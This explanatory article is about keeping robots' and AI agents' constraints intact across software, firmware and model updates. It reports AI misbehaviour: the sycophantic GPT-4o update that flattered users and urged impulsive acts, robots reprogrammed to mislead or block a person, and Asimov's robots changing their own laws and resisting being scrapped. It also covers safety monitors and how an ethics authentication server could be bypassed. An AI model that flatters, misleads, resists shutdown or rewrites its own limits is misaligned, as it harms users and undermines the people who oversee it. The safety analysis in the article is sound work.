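# Constraining robots and other artificial agents whose software and firmware can change after deployment

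## Constraints, and the parts of a machine that can change

ISO, the international standards body, defines a robot in *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) as a programmed, powered mechanism with a degree of autonomy that moves about, handles objects or positions them. The robot includes its control system, both hardware and software. Before a robot starts work near people, its makers and installers test it, checking, for instance, that it stops when someone presses the red button. If a technician installs new software months later, the arm, motors and button stay the same, but the tests were done on the old software, and nobody can see from the outside whether the results still hold.

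Universal Robots, a Danish manufacturer of robot arms, issued a safety notice about such a case. An error in versions 5.22 to 5.23 of its control software, and in versions 10.9 to 10.10 of a sister product, could interfere with the emergency stop's removal of power, contrary to IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines. The company withdrew those versions from download and told customers to install newer ones. An owner who had updated to an affected version from an earlier one would have installed the error by following the normal procedure.

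A constraint is a limit on what a machine may do that should hold whatever its task or orders. An emergency stop is one example. Other constraints cap the speed of an arm, keep a vehicle out of an area, or forbid a household robot from pointing a knife at someone. For the language models that increasingly direct robots, and for software agents with no body, constraints take the form of trained behaviour and written instructions.

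Forbidding change is hardly an option for industrial robots, because buyers pay for the ability to reprogram them. ISO's definition of an industrial robot includes the word "reprogrammable", which the International Federation of Robotics explains in *industrial robots* as meaning that people can change the programmed motions without physically altering the machine.

### The layers of a robot

The lowest layer of a robot is the circuitry of its processors and motor electronics. The chip manufacturer fixes these circuits at the factory, and afterwards they change only through damage, wear or replacement. The first code that the processor runs at start-up is also fixed, in memory that nobody can rewrite. On the Jetson computers that NVIDIA sells for robots and other devices, this code checks the next piece of software against cryptographic keys before running it, according to NVIDIA's *Secure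 Boot*. The keys are stored in fuses, parts of the chip that can be written only once. Under the procedure in NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide to Enable Secure Boot for Jetson Thor*, the company that builds the device generates the keys, burns the fuses and installs the operating system. The chip maker and the device maker therefore each set part of the lowest layers, and each does so only once.

Engineers call the first component in such a sequence the root of trust. They assume that it is correct, and the checks on all other software start from it. NVIDIA's *Understanding Security* describes a chain in which each layer guarantees that the next is trustworthy. On Jetson, the fuse-based check ends at the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, and everything loaded after it needs its own checks.

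Firmware is software stored in a device's chips that starts the device and runs its motors, sensors and radios. The manufacturer writes it, and owners or service technicians install new versions, perhaps a few times a year. Some changes are tiny. The only repair listed in Universal Robots' *Release note Software version 5.12.x.x* (2026), dated 7 April, corrects a limit on back-EMF (the voltage that a turning motor generates against its own supply) that could make joints report an error at start-up. Five weeks later, a release for a newer software line added support for redesigned joints. Universal Robots' *Release note Software version 5.25.x* (2026) requires owners of robots built before April 2026 to install that release when they receive such joints as spare parts, so a mechanical repair can require a software change. Joints also have their own update histories. In another release, Universal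 Robots fixed a bug that had kept certain spare joints, delivered with older software, from updating directly to recent versions. The parts responsible for safety also have firmware that can change, and Universal Robots' *Release note Software version 3.5.x.x* (2018) lists separate version numbers for "Safety A" and "Safety B" firmware.

Above the firmware, an operating system shares the processor, memory and network connection among programs. The robot's manufacturer usually supplies and updates it, though anyone with administrator access can alter it, and security patches may arrive every month. The control program turns a task into movements. The manufacturer provides the general part of it, and the customer provides the task program. ISO distinguishes the "task programmer", who prepares the task program, from the operator, who starts, monitors and stops the robot. A factory may switch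 task programs several times a day while it tries to keep the manufacturer's part unchanged. For example, Universal Robots plans a long-term version of its software, 5.26. It tells customers to test and approve ("qualify") the major release for their own use, and limits later patches to component compatibility, safety compliance and critical bugs.

Whether a software version is safe can depend on what the customer has connected to the robot. Universal Robots' *Unexpected Motion* (2021) warned that arms running version 5.9.3 or 5.9.4 could move unexpectedly. This could happen only if the robot had a particular handheld control panel, an external switch set to automatic mode, and no protective device on one of the stop inputs. A tester whose robot lacked the external switch would not have found the problem.

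Many newer robots also contain a neural network. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. These change when the developer retrains or replaces the network, which may be every few months. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with a copy and enough computing power can change them as often as they like. A limit instilled by training is also hard to inspect, because no single weight corresponds to a rule.

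The top layer consists of the instructions that a model reads before it acts and the memory it keeps of earlier work. Some developers put safety rules here. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested "constitutions" for robots, which are rules of safe behaviour written in ordinary language and placed in the model's prompt ahead of the task. They favour this medium because people can read and modify it. They also built a process that amends the rules automatically, which raised one constitution's agreement with human judgements of what is desirable from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best constitution reached 84.3%, so even with its rules intact the model disagreed with people on roughly one question in six. A developer or an owner can edit such a text in seconds. Stored memory may change with every task, often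 because the robot writes to it.

Changes to higher layers are cheaper and more frequent, and more people can make them. But each layer depends on those below it. A rule in the prompt does nothing unless the weights lead the model to follow it, and a speed limit in the control program is of little use if the firmware in a joint misreports the joint's speed.

### Four sources of change

An authorised update is a change by someone entitled to make it, such as the manufacturer. A fault is a defect or disturbance in the equipment, such as a flipped memory bit or a failed sensor. Unauthorised reprogramming is a change to code, settings or weights by someone not entitled to make it. The agent may also change itself by rewriting its instructions or memory or, if it keeps learning after sale, its weights. Theorists have studied whether an agent that modifies itself would keep its own limits.

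A defence against one of these may be useless against another. Checking cryptographic signatures can keep a stranger's software off a robot, but the emergency-stop error was in the manufacturer's own release, so the check would not have stopped it. Duplicate safety processors protect against a random fault in either one, but if both receive the same mistaken update, they fail together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts. Lawyers also distinguish substantial modifications, which are changes so large that the product must be assessed again.

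### Asimov's built-in laws

The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov imagined robots that would avoid most of these problems. His Three Laws of Robotics first appeared together in the short story "Runaround" (1942). Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Under the Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. Under the Third, it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two. In the stories, engineers build these laws into the circuitry of the robot's "positronic" brain.

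In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, Roger Clarke (1993), an Australian information technology consultant, examines Asimov's robot stories as thought experiments in engineering design. He draws attention to a passage in the first story, "Robbie", in which a character explains that the robot would be "completely inoperable" long before enough could go wrong to alter the First Law. The character is making a claim about how the robot is built. If the laws run through every circuit the robot needs to move, any damage that removes the laws also stops the robot immediately.

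Real robots lack this property. An arm with the faulty emergency-stop software could keep doing its ordinary work, because the code that moves the arm does not need a working stop function. Rules in a prompt are even less tied to the machine's operation. Sermanet and colleagues recall that roboticists who were asked in 2009 about building in Asimov's laws objected that the laws were in English and nobody could program that. Robots can now take their rules in English because of foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. But those rules are in the layer that is easiest to alter, about as far from the circuitry as they could be.

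### Clarke's meta-law

Asimov himself wrote a story about an altered law, and Clarke makes much of it. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), robots keep "rescuing" workers whose jobs expose them to short and relatively harmless doses of gamma radiation. Officials therefore obtain robots with a weakened First Law. These robots cannot injure a person, but they have no duty to prevent harm. Clarke explains why the omission undermines the half that remains. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards someone, because it would be quick and strong enough to catch the weight in time. Once the weight was falling, nothing would oblige it to do so. (Researchers have since made an ethical robot competitive or aggressive by changing one line of its program.)

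Officials ordered the change to the weakened robots for a sensible reason, so the assurance in "Robbie", which concerns only malfunctions, does not apply. Clarke concludes that designers would have to know how to prevent, detect and deal with both intentional and unintentional modifications of the laws. A law can also be modified in effect without changing its wording. In the novel *Robots and Empire*, the robots realise that designers could give different machines different descriptions of a human being, so that an unchanged First Law would not protect people who didn't fit a machine's description.

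Clarke argues that the assurance in "Robbie" could be true only if the robots also followed a rule that Asimov never wrote down. Under this rule, which he calls the meta-law, a robot may not act unless the other laws govern its actions. To obey it, a robot would need a higher-order controller that could detect any potential for non-compliance and then either report the problem or immobilise the robot. Clarke doubts that anyone could build such a controller, which he thinks might strain the technology, the underlying science and perhaps logic too. He infers that robotic behaviour can never be wholly automatic, because it depends on design and maintenance by someone outside the robot.

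The controller that checks the laws can itself fail or change, so something has to check the controller too, which creates a regress. Clarke therefore asks for second-order mechanisms to audit the first-order ones. Engineers have a more modest device called a safety monitor, which is a separate, simpler system that checks the main controller's commands and can override them. The monitor only has to recognise a command that breaks a limit, which is much easier than establishing whether the main controller still contains its rules, but it works only for limits simple enough to check this way.

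Clarke extended the idea to robots that build robots. His "procreation law" bars a robot from taking any part in designing or making another unless the laws will also bind the new one. Asimov's later fiction gives some reason to worry that robots might change their own laws. In *Robots and Empire*, robots begin to wonder whether they might modify the laws themselves if humans can, and they go on to adopt a "Zeroth Law" that ranks humanity above any individual.

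### Constraints that outlast their reasons

A constraint can also outlast the human values it reflects. Clarke imagined a future culture that gives moral weight to animals, or even to inanimate things, and inherits machines with the values of the late twentieth century. People would need a way to revise those machines. Clarke thought this would be difficult because most such values would be implicit, with effects scattered across the whole system, so no one could replace a module with a better one. He judged from fifty years of software maintenance that adapting an existing program is at least ten times harder than writing a new one for the same function. The Third Law would lead the old robots to resist being scrapped. Asimov's fictional manufacturer avoids the problem by leasing its robots and withdrawing them after at most 25 years.

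Written constitutions answer part of this worry. They keep the rules in one place, and Sermanet and colleagues decline to recommend a universal set because different legal, cultural and administrative settings call for different rules. But they also note that a very short, general constitution relies more on the underlying model being well-intended. Much of the constraint is then back in the weights, scattered as Clarke described. They found longer and more prescriptive constitutions more resilient when the underlying model was adversarial or compromised.

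A limit that nobody can remove cannot be corrected if it is wrong. Designers need constraints that authorized people can revise by a known procedure, but that a fault, an intruder or the agent itself cannot change.

### Three questions about any constraint

Clarke concluded that Asimov's stories, taken together, show that no set of rules can reliably constrain robots. Fiction cannot support so strong a conclusion. Asimov was pleased that the laws were ambiguous enough to supply him with plots, and stories that depend on failure cannot show how often failure would occur. "Reliably" also covers three questions that can have different answers: whether the constraint survives a change to the machine, whether anyone or anything detects its loss, and whether the machine then reaches a safe state.

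For trained models, survival is called tamper resistance, meaning how well a model's trained safeguards hold up under deliberate or accidental changes to the model. One tool for detection is attestation, a signed report from a device stating which software it has loaded. An accurate report can still leave the danger in place. A robot with version 5.22 of the Universal Robots software would correctly report that version, but only someone who knew about the error could act on it. In that case, the constraint did not reliably survive the update. The manufacturer found out and told its customers, and the remedy then depended on each owner installing a newer version.

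A safe state is a condition in which the machine can do no serious harm. For an industrial arm this often means standing still without power, but cutting the power to a drone in flight is the wrong response. Clarke's meta-law would immobilise a robot that had lost its laws. But he also noticed that if the laws do not operate while a robot waits, an attacker could disable a robot guard by ordering it to wait, and the guard would then stand by while someone came to harm.

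## How one changed line made an ethical robot competitive or aggressive

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, has built robots with a rule modelled on Asimov's First Law. In Asimov's stories, a robot breaks down before it can lose that law, but Winfield's rule was easy to reverse. When he and Dieter Vanderelst changed one line of a helpful robot's program, the robot began to obstruct or mislead the "person" it had been helping.

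Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, recalls that he thought ethical robots were impossible until 2014, when he changed his mind while thinking about someone about to walk into a hole in the pavement. A bystander who steps in has to predict what will happen otherwise. A robot can make the same prediction with a simulator, a kind of program that developers already use to test robot code. Winfield's team put a simulator, which they called a consequence engine, inside a robot. Every half-second, it simulated about 30 possible actions and rated the likely results for the robot and for a second robot that played the human. In every trial, the first robot left its path and intercepted the second before the second robot reached a danger zone. When the team added another "human" in danger, the first robot often dithered, because it could change its choice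 every half-second. In one run it intercepted neither, although it could easily have reached one.

In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield classifies this machine using the philosopher James Moor's categories. An implicit ethical agent is a machine designed to make harm less likely, such as a robot that halts when someone walks in front of it. An explicit ethical agent chooses its actions by applying ethical rules. Winfield counts his robot as explicit, but only in a limited sense, because it follows harm-minimising rules that its programmers wrote.

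### The shell game

*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) starts from an imaginary scene. A woman plays a shell game against a swindler and must guess which cup hides a ball. Her robotic assistant can see through the cups and points out the right one.

The researchers staged a version of this with two 60 cm tall humanoid Nao robots in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. A red robot played the human and a blue one the assistant. Two marked spots on the floor served as buttons, which the robots pressed by walking onto them. At the start of each trial, the assistant received the correct answer, and the red robot set off towards a button without knowing which was correct. Overhead cameras tracked both robots, and a desktop computer controlled them over WiFi.

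An extra program called an ethical layer ran on top of the assistant's ordinary controller, repeating its loop about once a second. It generated five possible actions and predicted the result of each: stay still, walk to the left button, walk to the right button, point to the left one, or point to the right one. It predicted where the human was going by comparing her direction of movement with the direction of each button and picking the closer match. It extended both robots' paths from their speeds, and if the paths came within half a metre of each other, it predicted that both robots would stop there, because both had obstacle avoidance. If the assistant pointed to a button, the layer always predicted that the human would go there. The layer then scored the predicted results and could override whatever the assistant was doing.

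### The scores and the changed line

The program calculated a desirability, q, for each predicted result, once for the human and once for the assistant:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the final distance in metres between that robot and the wrong button. The value is about 0.08 if the robot ends up on the wrong button, 0.5 if it stops 25 cm away, and 0.92 if it stops half a metre away.

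One line of code then computed each action's score from the two values. For the ethical robot, the score was the human's value. For the competitive robot, which the researchers also call egoistic, it was the robot's own value. For the aggressive robot, it was the negative of the human's value. The program carried out the highest-scoring action if the best and worst scores differed by more than 0.2.

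Suppose the buttons are 2 metres apart and the human is heading for the wrong one. The assistant could reach either button without crossing her path. It could also reach the wrong one before she does, which would make her stop half a metre short of it.

| Assistant's action | Human's final distance from the wrong button | Ethical score | Aggressive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays still | 0 m | 0.08 | −0.08 |
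| Points to the correct button | 2 m | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Points to the wrong button | 0 m | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Walks to the correct button | 0 m | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Walks to the wrong button | 0.5 m | 0.92 | −0.92 |

When the human heads for the wrong button, the ethical robot points to the correct one. Under the aggressive rule, that action ranks last and three others tie for first. Vanderelst and Winfield give no rule for breaking ties, but in their trials the aggressive robot stayed still and let her make the mistake. When she heads for the correct button, the aggressive robot's best action is to point to the wrong one.

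The competitive rule works by a much smaller margin. A robot waiting 1 metre from the wrong button already has a value of 0.9994 for itself, and walking to the correct button would raise this only to just under 1. The formula measures distance from the wrong button and gives no separate credit for pressing the correct one. A robot that always chooses the highest-scoring option, however small the difference, will still win the game.

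### What the robots did

Vanderelst and Winfield traced three runs for each combination of robot type and the human's first choice, 18 in all. When the human chose correctly, the ethical robot did nothing. When she chose wrongly, it waved its arms towards the correct button and she changed course. The competitive robot went to the correct button whatever she did. If she was heading there too, it blocked her way. Otherwise it ignored her, and she walked on to the wrong one. The aggressive robot pointed her away from the correct button when she had chosen it, and did nothing when she had not. It never went to the correct button, since it had no stake in winning.

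A human choosing at random without a robot would be right about half the time. In the traced runs, she always reached the correct button with the ethical robot and never with either altered robot, so she would have been better off with no robot than with an altered one.

The experiment used a very simple task and only a few runs. A robot played the human and always obeyed the assistant's gestures, whereas a person who had lost once by following them might stop. The researchers had full access to the program, so they showed what happens after someone changes the line but did not test how hard it would be for an outsider to reach it.

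### Whether the ability to help is an ability to harm

Vanderelst and Winfield call the result of these runs "hardly surprising" and conclude that the abilities an ethical robot needs "can always be corrupted to make unethical robots". Part of this is hard to dispute, because a robot that steers someone away from the wrong button must predict where she is going and what would make her turn, and it could use the same predictions to steer her towards that button. They expect the problem to grow because better ethical robots will need to model people's weaknesses, preferences and emotions.

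The conversion may not always be this easy. It took one line because the designers had reduced every judgement of value to one number, which Vanderelst and Winfield acknowledge was a feature of their implementation. When Winfield (2016) described the experiments in a blog post, *The Dark side of Ethical Robots*, two readers replied with designs that might resist such a change, though neither offered a test. One suggested separate processors, wired directly to the motors, that would shut the motors down whenever a pending movement would hurt someone. The other suggested using the same calculation to judge whether an action is ethical and whether it works, so that anyone who reversed it would get a robot that failed at whatever it attempted.

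The effect of reversing an ethical layer also depends on whether the layer can start actions or only forbid them. In the shell game it could do both. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey, describes a related robot by the same two researchers that had Asimov's three laws built in and a consequence engine that only ruled out actions. Reversing a layer of that kind could let harmful actions through, but only if the ordinary controller proposed them first.

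Leaving ethical rules out would not remove the dangerous abilities either. A driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will walk to avoid them, and anyone who controlled the car could use those predictions to hit them.

A change outside the scoring line could also have reversed the assistant's behaviour. The program took the identity of the correct button as an input. If the researchers had entered the wrong button, the ethical robot would have pointed the human away from the correct one and stayed still as she walked to the wrong one, even with its code unchanged. The aggressive robot did the same. An inspector who compared the ethical rules with the approved version would have found no difference. Asimov's laws have the same weakness because they depend on the robot's description of a human being.

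### A single point of vulnerability

In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a reply by eight researchers to two critics of ethical machines, Winfield returned to the experiments. He argues that a robot's ethical rules become "a single point of vulnerability" because they occupy only a few lines of code. He and Vanderelst had already argued that an attacker would find it far harder to turn an ordinary driverless car into a weapon than one whose behaviour depends on a small set of ethical rules.

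Winfield grants that any robot can be hacked, but argues that explicitly ethical robots are unusually vulnerable because the effects of compromising their rules would be so dangerous. However, greater potential harm does not make a robot easier to hack. The harm also depends heavily on the machine's body. A hijacked car can kill people whether or not it contains ethical rules, while a 60 cm Nao with reversed rules can do little more than make someone lose a game. An ethical layer does give an attacker a ready-made way to pick the worst action for a particular person. The experiments did not test whether this makes such robots easier to weaponise, because they included no attempt to subvert a robot without the layer.

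Keeping the rules in one place also helps defenders. Engineers can read a few lines, test them and check cryptographically that nobody has altered them. This is much harder when training has spread the limits through a network's weights.

Adam Poulsen, another of the eight, would give safety functions priority over ethical choices. He imagines an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user take over the steering and speed, out of respect for the user's independence, but locks the user out when a collision is imminent. Poulsen proposes this ordering as good general design, not as a defence against hackers. It would still help against them, because if someone reversed the wheelchair's ethical rules, the collision function would keep working unless the same change disabled it too. He also argues that the possibility of deliberate misuse is not a reason to stop research on ethical machines.

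### Asking a server for permission

Vanderelst and Winfield consider three ways in which harmful rules could get into a robot. A manufacturer might put them there to exploit customers, much as Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions tests. They see no technical remedy for this and rely instead on the fear of exposure and published standards for ethical robot design. A user or technician might choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose. Designers could prevent this by making the ethical rules impossible to adjust. The third possibility, which they consider the most serious, is that someone hacks the rules, perhaps across a whole fleet of driverless cars at once.

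In 2016, Winfield proposed protecting robots from hackers by having them contact an "ethics authentication server" over a secure connection. The server would send a robot the cryptographic "ethics ticket" it needed to switch on its ethical functions, but would not send one to a robot with altered rules.

In the 2016 draft of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), a refusal from the server disables the whole robot, whereas in the 2018 version it disables only the ethical rules and the robot carries on without them. The draft's approach resembles Clarke's meta-law, but it would let a network failure halt every robot that needed a ticket, and a car that halts in traffic may not be safe. The later approach would let an attacker remove a robot's ethical rules just by blocking its connection. That would have been fairly harmless in the shell game, where an assistant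 without its ethical layer would have stayed where it was and left the human to guess. It would be worse for a care robot that relied on the layer to notice that someone was about to fall.

Vanderelst and Winfield were not satisfied with either version. In the draft they doubted that a server would deter determined designers or hackers, and in 2018 they added that an attacker might steal the keys. Designers could bypass the server because whoever writes the robot's software decides whether it contacts the server. Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that engineering alone could not guarantee the security of ethical robots and called for legislation.

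### Later views

In 2016 Winfield still thought that the benefits of ethical robots far outweighed the risks. By 2018, in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, he was no longer sure, and had serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars. He still held that designers must make every robot implicitly ethical. The title of his 2025 talk repeated the doubt, although he also said that no explicitly ethical robots were in real-world use and that there would probably be none for some years. Cave, Nyrup and colleagues are more favourable to the field. Their *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* surveys the risks of building ethical machines but finds good initial reasons for pursuing the work.

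As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated the shell-game experiments. The 2016 draft has placeholders for the links to its data and code, and the published version omits the data section. The missing code matters little for the claim about the changed line, because a programmer could rebuild the scoring rules from the formula in an afternoon. A replication would be more informative if it replaced the red robot with a person and measured how long people keep following a robot that points them the wrong way.

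## Authorised updates and the safety evidence they invalidate

Unlike Vanderelst and Winfield, who changed their robot's behaviour on purpose, manufacturers sometimes change a robot's behaviour by accident when they install new software for good reasons. These changes can reach thousands of machines within days.

Engineers prepare an update by combining new code, settings or weights into a numbered version, testing it, and signing it cryptographically so that each machine can check where it came from. The law may require approval for some updates. Machines then download the version from a server, usually while the old one keeps running, and restart into the new one when it is safe to stop, as a driverless car can at its depot. Each machine reports its new version number, so a company that owns its fleet can see how many machines have installed the update. A company that sells robots to factories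 often has to wait for its customers to install the update.

### Sound changes with bad effects elsewhere

The programs inside a machine rely on one another, so improving one can disrupt another that hasn't changed. This happened in 2025 to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Its cars already had features that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With this method, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus. The older features then moved the car past the bus's flashing red lights and extended stop arm.

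Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The software release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident occurred on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a correction so that the cars no longer ranked getting out of the way above staying stopped for a school bus. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

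It is still unclear whether the correction was enough. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 of the cars because most of the reported incidents had happened after the correction, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No" and the car drove on, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

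An update can also change the timing of programs that exchange no data with the updated one. If a new vision program uses more of a shared processor, the code that checks for obstacles may run late. A robot moving at 2 metres per second travels another 20 centimetres for every tenth of a second of delay.

New configuration files can do as much damage as new code. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows computers, and it frequently sends this software configuration files describing new kinds of attack. In February 2024, the company released a template for these descriptions that defined 21 input fields, but the software supplied only 20 inputs. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why the mismatch went unnoticed. The tests and the first configurations accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software never had to read it. On 19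 July, a new file required a specific value in that field. The software tried to read a 21st input that did not exist, and Windows crashed. A separate program had checked the file beforehand but missed the error because it was also designed on the assumption that there would be 21 inputs.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then the update had affected an estimated 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines (Microsoft, *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage*, 2024).

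When a retrained model develops a problem, even its developer may struggle to tell which change caused it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's written rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, so the update had weakened a constraint.

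According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had combined several changes that looked beneficial separately, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and reported no results from models trained with the changes added one at a time, which would be the natural way to test it. ChatGPT had about 500 million active users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

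### What a record without failures proves

All three companies had evidence that their earlier software worked. Knowing how much a clean record proves helps us judge how much of that evidence is lost when the software is updated.

Suppose a machine has the same unknown probability p of failing in each of n independent trials. The probability that it gets through all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a record this clean would turn up only 5% of the time:

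(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the machine fails at most about 1% of the time.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as a trial, a fleet must drive 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

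Showing that the cars are better takes far longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that showing a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles of driving, but objects that the underlying model uses a normal distribution and is inaccurate when crashes are few.

The 3/n rule assumes that the test miles resemble the miles the cars will drive in service. It also assumes that the trials are independent, which is doubtful when the same car drives through the same junction every morning. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives a way to include doubts about independence in the calculation, and warns that ignoring them can make the results far too optimistic. The rule also assumes that p stays constant, and an update may change it.

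Strictly, the count of test miles restarts with each software update. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that testing supports a claim about reliability only if it used the same version of the software, and that every version needs some testing on the road. Developers can't drive the full required distance for every version. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would need about 15 months to cover 275 million miles, but Waymo began replacing its August 2025 software after 11 weeks.

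Injuries are more common than deaths, so a test based on them takes fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock's figures include 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and at that rate the same formula requires only 3.9 million miles without an injury. The imaginary fleet would drive that far in a week. But cars exactly as safe as human drivers would cause about three injuries over that distance, so only a much safer fleet would be likely to pass. An injury count is also weak evidence of whether the cars stop for school buses, since the faulty Waymo release led to no collisions.

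### Carrying evidence over to a new version

Discarding all the earlier safety evidence seems wasteful when an update changes a few lines of code out of millions. Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Peter Bishop and their colleagues have studied for years how much of that evidence an assessor may keep. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which revises what assessors believed before the tests in light of the results. The method is conservative because assessors commit only to the few prior beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the worst case for everything else.

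An invented example shows how this works. Assessors are 90% confident that a car's software contains no fault that could cause a serious crash. They have no idea how often it would fail if it did contain one. The car then completes a long period of driving without such a crash. Let x be the probability that faulty software would have got through that period. The probability of getting through a second period of the same length is

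(0.9 + 0.1x²) / (0.9 + 0.1x)

The assessors can claim at least 97.4% without knowing x, because that is the result at the least favourable value of x, about 0.49. A severe fault would probably have appeared already, and a mild one would probably not appear next time either.

Suppose the manufacturer then issues an update, and the assessors are 95% confident, whatever the earlier record, that it made the software no more likely to fail. They can still claim 0.95 × 97.4%, or about 92.5%, for the next period. More driving with the old version would push the 97.4% towards 100%, but the product could never exceed 95%. Those miles contain no information about faults that the update introduced, so confidence in the update has to come from other evidence, such as an analysis of what changed.

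Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini address updates in a 2024 conference paper on predicting a changed system's reliability from its record before the change. Their argument also needs some initial confidence that the software is free of faults, and a companion paper from the same year examines how the prediction depends on such beliefs. For driverless cars, Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues found in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) that prior knowledge helps substantially if the design justifies strong expectations of safety before road testing starts. Without those expectations, some reliability targets remain too high to verify in practice.

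Being certain that a new version is better does not make it safe to reuse old beliefs about reliability unchanged. Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao proved this in a 2020 paper on replacing software with a "thought-to-be-better" version. For example, a product might be equally likely to be flawless or to fail on every run, so ten clean runs would prove it flawless. An update then improves the flawed kind so that it fails on only 1% of runs. The product is now at least as good as before in every case, but ten clean runs of the new version leave a 47% chance that it is the flawed kind, while someone who started from the old beliefs would put that chance at zero.

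CrowdStrike had relied on an informal argument of this type. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists the grounds for releasing the July file: a stress test in March, trust in the program that checked new files, and earlier successful releases. None of those four releases had used the 21st field. A mathematical version of the argument would have required someone to quantify the claim that the new file was like the old ones, though it would not have revealed the mismatch.

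### Regression tests

A regression test checks that a new version still does what the old one did correctly. Engineers keep a collection of situations, each with a required outcome, and run every new version through all of them. If a result is worse than before, they hold back the release until they have explained or fixed the problem. After an incident, they add the situation that caused it to the collection.

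CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases for the template all accepted any value in the 21st field. A regression test that required a specific value there would have crashed the test computer and exposed the fault immediately. CrowdStrike now requires such a test for each field of every template.

OpenAI's checks before a release did not include a test for sycophancy, although its researchers had discussed the risk. The results of its standard behaviour tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because the users who tried it liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision, and said it would add sycophancy tests and let behavioural problems block a release even when other measurements looked good.

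In Waymo's case, testing the prediction program on its own might have shown only improvement. To catch the problem, engineers would have had to simulate the whole driving system with a school bus that stayed stopped long enough for the car to treat it as an obstruction. They would have had to think of that situation in advance, which is much harder than recognising it after it has happened.

### Staged release

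In a staged release, the developer first installs the update on a small group of machines, called canaries. Engineers watch these machines for a set period, looking for crashes, unusual behaviour or complaints. If they find no problems, they extend the update to a larger group and wait again, and they can stop the release at any stage.

CrowdStrike already released its program code in stages, first to its own computers and then to early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company treated configuration files as data, so it sent them out without these stages and gave customers no choice of version. A canary release would almost certainly have caught the faulty July file, since affected computers crashed soon after receiving it. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these files in stages and given customers more control over when they arrive.

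OpenAI first tested its update on a small number of users, and the update passed. The company was measuring whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery, so testing on more users would have produced similarly favourable results.

Rare failures are also hard to catch with a canary release. If a car wrongly passes 1% of the school buses it meets, the 3/n rule implies that the canary cars need about 300 encounters for a 95% chance of at least one mistake, and they might have no encounters during the school holidays.

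A staged release also slows down repairs. Waymo took 12 days, from 5 to 17 November, to install its school bus correction across the fleet, and the last of the 12 citations dates from 14 November. *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* (Transport Topics, 2025) reported the Austin school district's complaint that five violations had occurred after Waymo reassured it about software updates in a letter of 5 November. Some of those cars may still have had the old software, since the installation had only begun that day.

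### Rollback

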